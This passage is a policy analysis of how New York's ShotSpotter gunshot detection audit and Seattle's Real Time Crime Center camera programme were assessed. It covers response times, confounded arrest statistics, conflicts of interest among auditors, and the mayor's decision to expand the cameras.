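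The police's argument also has a weakness. A gun, a bullet casing, a video, a witness or a 911 call reporting a shooting counts as confirmation, so most of the 771 unconfirmed alerts probably had neither a caller nor physical evidence. Some would still have been real, since revolvers leave no casings behind and people who often hear gunfire may not call the police. But the police kept no record of alerts they confirmed later, so they could not show that many were real.

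They told the auditors that they were open to a better standard but that nobody had recommended one. The police could test the system by safely firing guns at known places and setting off fireworks at others, without warning the company. This would show how many shots the system misses and how often it mistakes other noises for gunfire. They could also pick 200 unconfirmed alerts at random, return in daylight to look for bullet holes and casings, and collect nearby video. If they found signs of gunfire at 20 places, at least a tenth of those alerts were real. Finding nothing at the others would be weaker evidence that those alerts were false, but far better evidence than a quick look at night.

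Neither test would show whether the alerts save lives or help catch gunmen. The city needs a control group to find that out, and it once had one. In 2015 the first sensors covered 14 police precincts. Five others, which had 250 shootings between them in 2014, did not get sensors until 2016, 2017 or 2018, for reasons the auditors could not explain. Researchers could compare the two groups on what happened to victims and how many shootings the police solved. With so few shootings, they would probably detect only a large effect. A pilot can also include a comparison from the start, and the City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* lists one in Durham, North Carolina, that academics evaluated.

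### How much faster officers arrive

The police's main argument for ShotSpotter is that it speeds up their response. According to publicly reported figures, officers reached alerts five minutes faster than 911 calls, but the 911 calls included all critical incidents, such as robberies and burglaries. The auditors compared alerts only with calls about shots fired outdoors. In June 2023 officers reached alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than those calls, taking 3 minutes 50 seconds rather than 5 minutes 28 seconds.

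The police replied that this leaves out the time people take to ring 911, which nobody can know. That is a fair objection, but the alerts are also delayed, arriving an average of 43 seconds after the noise. Counting from the shot itself, officers would arrive 55 seconds sooner with an alert if the caller rang at once, and nearly four minutes sooner if the caller waited three minutes. Callers would have to wait just over four minutes on average for officers to arrive five minutes sooner with an alert.

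The police could in fact estimate that wait. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June, 89 also had a 911 call. The sensors recorded when the shot was fired and the 911 system recorded when the call came in, so the delay is the difference between the two times. The remaining 33 shootings, 27 per cent, are the audit's best evidence for the system, because nobody called 911 about them.

The auditors also estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts. Those hours were wasted only where there had been no gunfire.

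### Who could use each report

Specialists have made the most effective use of the impact statements, though the statements are meant for the public. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025) wrote to the inspector alleging that detectives had broken the rules in the facial recognition statement, which bars them from searching photographs outside the police's own collection without approval. The Society asked the inspector to include the results of any investigation in the next audit. It also described the case of Trevis Williams, whom police had arrested that April after a facial recognition search, although he was eight inches taller than the suspect. He spent two days in custody before the case was dismissed. The inspector included the letter in the November 2026 report.

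A resident without a lawyer can do much less with an impact statement. The Act gives council members no vote on whether the police can use a tool, though they have changed the law. The inspector's reports are mostly advice to the police, who reply formally. The police sent their reply to the drone report, NYPD (2025), to the mayor, the council's speaker and the inspector.

The New York City Comptroller addressed the ShotSpotter audit to the city's residents. The Comptroller's short summary for them, *NYPD's Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024), has a section headed "Why does it matter for New Yorkers?" Residents can learn from it what the alerts lead to, and officials negotiating the next contract can see what is wrong with the formula. Officers responding to an alert could also use the figures, since a person standing nearby may have heard only a firework. But the main figures are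 monthly citywide totals, which are little help in judging a particular alert.

The auditors asked the police to publish such data regularly, but the police would not commit to this, warning that "parties that are not familiar with the data could misinterpret the information". Lander's remark about car backfires suggests the worry was reasonable, but his mistake would have been easy to spot if the police had published the confirmed, unfounded and unconfirmed alerts separately.

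| | Inspector general | Comptroller |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the assessor? | The city, under the POST Act | Nobody in the police: the comptroller is elected and has his own power to audit |
| Who paid? | The city | The city |
| What data could it see? | The statements, police staff and documents; at first, a list of tools that did not explain what each could do | Alerts, 911 calls, shootings, contracts and invoices; not the exact location of the sensors |
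| Who could read the result? | Anyone | Anyone |
| What changed? | The council amended the law and the police rewrote their statements | The police agreed to pay bills on time and to pursue the company over low scores |

The comptroller's main recommendation was that the police should not renew the contract in December 2024 without a proper evaluation. The police replied that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public and that there was no time for an evaluation, although almost six months remained. They went ahead with a renewal, which Lander refused to register in February 2025 because it included an option for an extra year that the city's purchasing rules did not allow. He said the audit played no part in the decision because the comptroller can reject a contract only on procedural grounds.

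## Seattle: several assessors for one police camera centre

In 2024, New York's police said they had no time to evaluate their gunshot detector before renewing the contract. Seattle opened its Real Time Crime Center, a police control room for camera feeds and other data, in May 2025 and hired evaluators within two months. The city then decided to double the number of areas with police cameras without waiting for the evaluators' results.

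Four outside bodies have examined the centre or are still examining it: researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, the city's inspector general for public safety, the city auditor, and the Policing Project at New York University's law school. The police have also analysed it, and only they have published a figure for its effect. That figure does not separate the centre's effect from that of the kind of case it works on.

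### What the analysts can see

The centre puts 911 calls, officers' locations, police cameras and traffic cameras on one live map, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025). At first the map also included licence-plate readers on patrol cars. When a call comes in, an analyst opens the nearest cameras, pans and zooms them, and tells the responding officers what is happening. The Urbanist reported in 2025 that two analysts worked from 8 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day.

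By autumn 2026 the police had about 308 cameras of their own at 62 locations. Analysts could watch more than 500 cameras in total, including traffic cameras and those of businesses that had volunteered their feeds. The owners of about 900 more had agreed to hand over footage on request.

The software is Fusus, made by Axon, which also makes Tasers. GeekWire's *It's a game changer* describes how an analyst can search video for words such as "red shirt" or "black Toyota", and how the software flags possible matches for a person to check. Fusus does not use facial recognition, which the police have ruled out. In a police test, a search for somebody in grey trousers and a grey shirt returned a pigeon. False matches can be dangerous. In 2025 police elsewhere in the country handcuffed a 16-year-old after his school's camera software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun.

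The police put the centre's cameras where they have recorded the most serious crime, much as they would use a forecast map to decide where to send patrols, although the centre does not forecast crime. Anything the cameras pick up goes into the same crime records. Mayor Katie Wilson, repeating a police figure, has said that the cameras cover 1 per cent of the city, where about 20 per cent of crime occurs.

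### The impact report and the community group

Seattle's surveillance ordinance goes further than New York's POST Act because it gives the city council a vote. A city department that wants a new surveillance technology must first write an impact report and take public comments. A Community Surveillance Working Group then assesses the effect on privacy and civil liberties, and the council decides whether to approve the technology. Each year, the inspector general reviews the surveillance technologies the police use, and the city auditor reviews those other departments use, according to the Seattle City Auditor.

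The working group advised against the cameras and the centre in July 2024. It thought they could infringe the rights to protest and to be free from unreasonable searches, and that pointing cameras at high-crime neighbourhoods could lead to over-policing of minorities. The council still approved a two-year pilot that October.

The working group had much less say in the next expansion, which added three more areas and the traffic cameras. The police treated it as a "material update" to the existing impact reports. The ordinance requires no new assessment for an update, so the group only received a notification, according to a City of Seattle review of the process. Skipping a new assessment makes sense for a change of supplier or a software patch, but much less for an update that adds hundreds of cameras.

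### What would count as success

Seattle Police Department's *Public Space Cameras (CCTV)*, a page for residents, lists the goals for the cameras: less violent crime, faster responses to the most urgent calls, no increase in "police over-presence", a measure of unequal impact, and more trust. West Seattle Blog's *City Council votes to expand surveillance-camera network for SPD's Real-Time Crime Center* (2025) adds others, including fewer 911 calls from the chosen areas and little displacement of crime to other places. The police also promised to report harmful side effects such as over- or under-policing, and both pages include a pledge to end the programme if data suggest it doesn't work.

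Few police forces have promised to measure so much, but none of the goals has a numerical target. Some results could also be read as good or bad. For example, 911 calls could rise because residents trust the police more. "Unequal impact" has no stated benchmark, and how even-handed LASER's list looked in Los Angeles depended on the benchmark used.

In August 2025 Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck proposed that any future evaluation include a controlled test of whether the cameras deterred violent crime, human trafficking and persistent felonies. If they did not, the mayor would have to consider switching them off. The public safety committee rejected the amendment. *City Expands Police Surveillance Despite Overwhelming Opposition, Concerns About Civil Liberties*, Barnett's article for the local news site PubliCola, gives the members' reasons. Bob Kettle, the committee's chair, expected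 the cameras to have other benefits, such as helping with prosecutions. Sara Nelson said it was very difficult to draw causal conclusions when so many things affect crime.

Nelson was right about the difficulty, but it is a reason to plan the comparison before the cameras go up, because afterwards there may be no comparable place without them. The full council voted 7 to 2 for the expansion in September 2025, less than four months after the centre opened.

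### Three times as many arrests

The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (March 2026) covers 220,000 responses to 911 calls between the centre's launch and the end of February. It concludes that officers and detectives were three times more likely to arrest the offender when they worked with the centre's analysts. The headline describes this as tripling the odds that a victim "receives justice".

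Justice here means an arrest, so the figure includes people whom prosecutors later released or a court acquitted. The wording also does not distinguish the odds of an arrest from the chance of one. If officers make an arrest in 10 per cent of calls, the odds are 1 to 9. Tripling the odds gives 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance, while tripling the chance gives 30 per cent. The difference is small when arrests are rare.

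The larger problem is that the calls the analysts helped with very probably differed from the rest. The announcement does not describe the differences or mention any adjustment for the type of crime, the place or the time. An analyst has more reason to open a camera for a fight in progress than for a bicycle stolen overnight, and officers are far more likely to arrest somebody at the fight.

This can matter a lot. Suppose the police answer 10,000 calls and the analysts make no difference to any of them.

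| Type of call | Calls | Arrests | Share with an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in progress, analyst helped | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| Crime in progress, no analyst | 1,300 | 260 | 20% |
| Crime already over, analyst helped | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Crime already over, no analyst | 7,700 | 154 | 2% |
| **All calls with an analyst** | 1,000 | 146 | 14.6% |
| **All calls without** | 9,000 | 414 | 4.6% |

Arrests are three times as common in the calls with an analyst, although the analysts contributed nothing. The real bias could also run the other way. Detectives may ask for help mostly when they have no suspect, and the raw comparison would then understate the centre's value. The published figure cannot show which way the bias runs.

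The police also defined the centre's "support" for a case broadly. The Policing Project's auditors found that any action by an analyst counted, such as checking one camera, whether or not it produced anything useful. The police could therefore credit the centre with a success when an analyst had looked at an empty street while officers were already handcuffing a suspect.

The police could run a better test with the same records. The centre closes at 3 a.m., so they could compare arrests for calls at around 2.30 a.m. with arrests for the same kinds of call at around 3.30 a.m., and use the months before the centre opened to allow for ordinary differences between the two times. This would measure only the effect of live help, since analysts can look at stored footage in the morning. The police could also compare similar calls from just inside and just outside the cameras' view.

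Police figures for homicide have varied. In February 2026 Shon Barnes, then the police chief, credited the centre with helping detectives make arrests in 53 per cent of the previous year's homicide cases. The police told the auditors that it had assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped to close 10 of them. In November the interim chief, Andre Sayles, said it had helped to solve 17 homicides, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026). His figure was most likely the number of cases in which the centre had assisted.

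Sayles also told reporters that the cameras were a big part of the reason Seattle had no homicides in June. One month is very little evidence, because a city that averages three homicides a month would have a month with none about once every 20 months by chance alone.

The announcement says the centre helps victims of colour, but its evidence is that Black Americans are 12 times as likely as White Americans to die in firearm homicides, and that the police put cameras where violence is concentrated. Those facts show who might benefit but not that anyone did, and the working group had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same choice of locations. The announcement also doesn't count the people officers stopped because an analyst had picked out the wrong person. In its one detailed case, an analyst checking on a reported overdose noticed a man dressed like the suspect in an assault two weeks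 earlier. Officers confirmed the match before arresting him, but many people own similar clothes, and an announcement would not include cases in which the match was wrong.

### The study of effects

The inspector general hired the University of Pennsylvania's Crime and Justice Policy Lab to find out whether the centre works. Anthony Braga and Lisa Barao lead the study, according to the Seattle Mayor's Office (2025). Braga also co-wrote the review that found no link between how close evaluators were to police programmes and the size of the effects they reported. South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras?* puts the study's cost at about $375,000 and says the researchers will examine investigations, police operations and how safe residents feel.

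Officials told a council committee in July 2025 to expect an interim report in mid-2026 and a final one in mid-2027, according to a summary by Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. No interim report appears to be public as of early December 2026, and news coverage of the mayor's November decision mentions no results from the study.

Barry Friedman, the founder of the Policing Project, has explained that such a study is hard because researchers need a control group and need to know whether detectives would have solved a case some other way. The second is especially hard to establish in Seattle, because police have always collected footage from shops and apartment buildings. When police showed reporters in 2025 how the centre had helped to catch a shooting suspect, the video combined a city camera with footage from county drones, businesses and the top of an apartment building,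 so the case doesn't show what the city's camera added.

Seattle's delay in installing some police cameras may have given the researchers an unplanned control group. Cameras went up in 2025 along Third Avenue downtown, on Aurora Avenue North and in the Chinatown-International District. The police had also chosen part of Capitol Hill and streets around Garfield High School in the Central District, but the mayor kept the new cameras out of both until November 2026. Because the police thought all five places needed cameras, the two without them are a fairer comparison than the rest of the city.

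Five areas is even fewer than Shreveport's six districts, so the researchers could detect only a large effect. The waiting areas may also have had some police cameras. In an article for The Urbanist, *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, Sundberg (2026) cites a report of a police camera on a rooftop in Capitol Hill and an activist group's claim that there are others on a police station. The researchers would need a complete list of cameras and the date each went live.

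### Two reviews by the city

Two city offices published reports within days of each other in autumn 2026. The inspector general's annual review, released on 30 September, examined the police cameras, licence-plate readers and the centre's software. The headline of KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026) refers to the count of more than 1,300 cameras connected to the centre or registered with it.

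The most important finding was that analysts could open a camera without entering a case number or any other reason, although police rules forbid them to watch people without a reported incident. The inspector general wrote that the police therefore had no way to "prevent, control or audit improper use", according to *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026), an account on the activist news site Through the Static that quotes the review at length. The police page for residents says that the system logs everything users do. That is compatible with the finding, because a log may record that an analyst watched a camera on Aurora Avenue for ten minutes at 11 p.m., but not whether the analyst was investigating a robbery or watching a former partner.

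The reviewers checked the 2025 logs and found no sign that analysts had shared footage outside the department or let unauthorised people in. They also found five places where cameras could see into private spaces, for example through apartment and hotel windows. They told the police to require a reason for each viewing by 16 October, to bring licence-plate searches into line with policy, and to write rules for privately owned cameras by 15 March 2027. The city's impact reports had barely considered private cameras, although these cameras make up most of the network.

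The inspector general's staff were more reassuring when they briefed a council committee on 8 December. They said police safeguards now require a 911 call or an active case number before anyone reviews footage, according to KIRO 7's *Surveillance camera debate renewed after Seattle OIG releases Real Time Crime Center* (2026). This may be the rule the staff had asked for in September, or it may apply only to recorded video, not to live viewing.

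The city auditor's review covered traffic cameras, which belong to the transportation department. Sundberg reports that it found the centre streaming traffic cameras it had no authority to use, and that federal agencies had access to the department's camera data. Axios' *How Seattle's surveillance could threaten its safe haven promises* (2025) reports that an earlier review had found incomplete access logs and missing records of where the department put its cameras. The department told Axios that it was tying every login to an individual and keeping records of new camera positions.

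The ordinance divides assessment by who owns the equipment, which suited Seattle when traffic cameras were used only for traffic. When the police can watch a traffic camera, one office reviews the camera and another reviews the police who watch it. Each office could find no problems with its part even though nobody had checked the connection between the two.

### The chief on the auditor's board

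Wilson opposed the cameras as a candidate. Before taking office she told The Burner, a Seattle news site, that she would not allow further expansion without an independent review of the cameras' "effectiveness and their impact". On 19 March 2026 she paused the expansion, left the existing cameras running, and announced that the Policing Project would audit privacy and data handling. She did not make the expansion wait for the University of Pennsylvania's study of effectiveness.

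Days later, Barnett reported in *What Is the NYU Policing Project* that Barnes, the police chief, had been on the Policing Project's advisory board since late 2025. When Barnett asked about this on Monday 23 March, the mayor's office at first said only that Wilson knew. Barnes resigned from the board the same day. He said he had not yet attended a meeting, board members had no influence on the research, and he wanted to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The mayor's office added that nobody had consulted him about choosing the auditor.

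Critics also objected that Kathleen O'Toole, a former Seattle police chief who had helped oversee the search that led to Barnes's appointment, was still on the advisory board. They criticised the project's past funding from Axon, whose cameras and software it was about to audit, and from Mark43, which sells software to police. In 2022, students at New York University had demanded that the project refuse money from police technology companies, saying the companies expected research that promoted their products in return. South Seattle Emerald reported that Los Angeles activists accused the project of helping police to write rules that let them use such products. The mayor's office had not invited other organisations to bid for the audit, which cost about $500,000. Wilson said this was because time was short.

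The project's record partly answers these objections. Axon funded the project's work on the company's AI ethics board between 2019 and 2022. The project gave up that work, and Friedman left the board, when Axon announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools. In 2020 the project audited a Baltimore programme that filmed the city from an aircraft, and found that police were keeping footage almost indefinitely despite a 45-day limit. A federal appeals court later ruled the programme unconstitutional. Friedman told Barnett that Mark43 no longer funded the project. The mayor's office said that community groups had recommended the project, and that the project had disagreed with the police on licence-plate readers.

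The chief's seat seems the least of these concerns, because he held it for only a few months and gave it up before the work began. O'Toole's seat and the project's past income from Axon are better grounds for doubt, but neither made pay for writing the audit depend on its findings, as it could have in Los Angeles, where JSS helped to run LASER and then measured it.

The strongest objection is that the Policing Project's outlook may have limited the questions it asked. In its statement on the Seattle audit, the project said that such centres may have public safety benefits but carry real risks to civil rights. It says it prefers regulating police technology to banning it. An honest auditor with that outlook could still produce a list of improvements for a programme that some residents want the city to close. Disclosing the preference would not fix this. The mayor could have asked a second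 body to make the case for closure, or waited for evidence about whether the cameras were worth regulating.

### The audit's nineteen recommendations

The audit came out on 9 November. The auditors recommended 19 changes and took no position on whether the city should expand the centre. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest account.

Their most ambitious proposal was to require a warrant before police go back through stored footage to follow one person's past movements. They regard this as a search. Police could still track somebody without a warrant in an emergency, such as a shooting, and could still check the cameras at a crime scene to see who had been there. Getting a warrant would delay investigators somewhat. Police normally delete footage after five days, but they could save the video at once and ask a judge before searching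 it.

Many of the other problems came from unwritten rules. The police keep most video for five days, but the law allows 30, and the department could change its practice without telling anyone. In its original impact report, the department said it was drafting an overall surveillance policy, but in July 2025 it had no firm date for finishing one. Axon had also promised only informally to leave new surveillance features off by default. The written rule for using the centre referred to "serious and violent" crimes, which the police interpreted to include misdemeanours of all kinds.

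The police keep footage saved as evidence indefinitely. The auditors wanted them to delete it once they no longer need it, because a federal agency could subpoena it, or anyone could request it under the public records law without giving a name or a reason. Laws that let residents inspect their government can also expose the people it films. Deleting the footage protects those people better than trying to keep it secret.

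The auditors also found that the software did not log some AI searches (FOX 13 Seattle, *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video*, 2026). They wanted a public dashboard showing how the police use the centre (Gaitán, *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools*, 2026). A dashboard would help residents, but if it used the police's definition of "support", it would publish the programme's weakest figure every month. It would be more useful if it separated cases in which footage identified a suspect from those in which an analyst only looked at footage, and included mistaken stops.

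The audit did not measure the centre's effects, although the auditors called the evidence that such centres help to solve or prevent crime "thin". They did not examine the licence-plate readers, which the city had switched off because of a new state law. *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that they did not analyse cybersecurity either. Wilson had told reporters in March that she would probably expand the programme if the audit found everything secure and raised no worry about federal access. The audit did not test whether everything was secure, and it did raise a worry about federal access.

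### The decision a day later

On 10 November Wilson announced that the city would turn the stadium cameras back on and install the new ones in Capitol Hill and the Central District. She made some of the audit's recommendations conditions of the decision. KIRO 7 reported that the city would spend several months working through the rest, including those on how long police can keep video and who can see it. Wilson said she saw no "really big gaps" that made her fear misuse of the data in the next five months.

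The warrant requirement was missing. Barnett (2026), in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*, reports that Wilson dismissed a question about it by saying that police did not use the centre to follow people after the fact. A police spokesman agreed, saying that tracking somebody from camera to camera would be too cumbersome. According to Barnett's account of the audit, however, officers do go back through footage to follow suspects. The two sides may have meant different things, since reviewing one camera after a robbery is not the same as reconstructing somebody's day. But if police never track people this way, a warrant rule would not hinder their current work, and it would already be in place when better software makes such tracking easy. Because some searches are not logged, nobody outside the department can check the police's claim.

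Wilson also promised to shut down the cameras for at least 60 days if the city received a request from law enforcement that it could not legally refuse. The council had authorised a pause of that length in 2025. A shutdown would stop new recording, but a subpoena covers existing video, so deletion rules protect people better. Those were among the rules the city had yet to write.

When asked about the evidence, Wilson accepted that no "controlled experiment" had shown that the cameras work. She relied on conversations with the centre's staff and officers, and on the argument that a short-staffed department needs help. That is a reasonable basis for a small trial, but weaker support for doubling the areas covered when researchers are already studying the question.

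| Decision | When | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Council approves the pilot | October 2024 | Impact report; the working group's advice against it |
| Police ask to expand | June 2025 | Three weeks of operation |
| Council votes to expand | September 2025 | Less than four months of operation; no evaluation |
| Mayor pauses the new cameras | March 2026 | The police's own analysis, published that month |
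| Mayor turns on the stadium cameras for the World Cup | June 2026 | No outside assessment of the centre |
| Mayor resumes the expansion | 10 November 2026 | The two city reviews; the rights audit, one day old; no published study of effects |

In their June 2025 request, the police also asked to make the programme permanent, as Sundberg reported in *SPD wants to stop calling its surveillance program a "pilot"*. Officials often have to make such decisions while researchers are still collecting data. But Seattle's expansion was not an emergency, and the mayor had already waited eight months for the audit.

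Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project had been fairly optimistic the day before that the city would adopt the recommendations, because the mayor's office had asked for the audit. The inspector general's advice had no such backing, but it came with deadlines. The mayor could sensibly have combined the two by setting a date for each recommendation before any new camera went live.

### Who assessed the centre

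| | Police analysts | University of Pennsylvania | Inspector general and city auditor | Policing Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the assessor? | The police | The inspector general | Nobody in the police: the ordinance requires yearly reviews | The mayor, without inviting bids |
| Who paid? | The police | The city, about $375,000 | The city | The city, about $500,000 |
| What data could it see? | 911 responses and arrests | Police data on the centre's use and on investigations | Policies, camera views and user logs, which gave no reason for each viewing | Police policies and practices, with help from staff and outside groups; no cybersecurity tests |
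| Who could read the result? | Anyone, but without the method | No published result yet | Anyone | Anyone |
| What changed? | Officials cited it in favour of the cameras | Nothing yet | The police were to require a reason for each viewing | The expansion went ahead with some conditions |

The two outside studies together cost about a quarter of the $3.5 million, including staff, that the city spent on the cameras in 2025. The University of Pennsylvania's final report is due in mid-2027, about when the two-year pilot ends. By then Seattle should have cameras in six areas instead of three, and the police will have to say what result would count as "ineffective".
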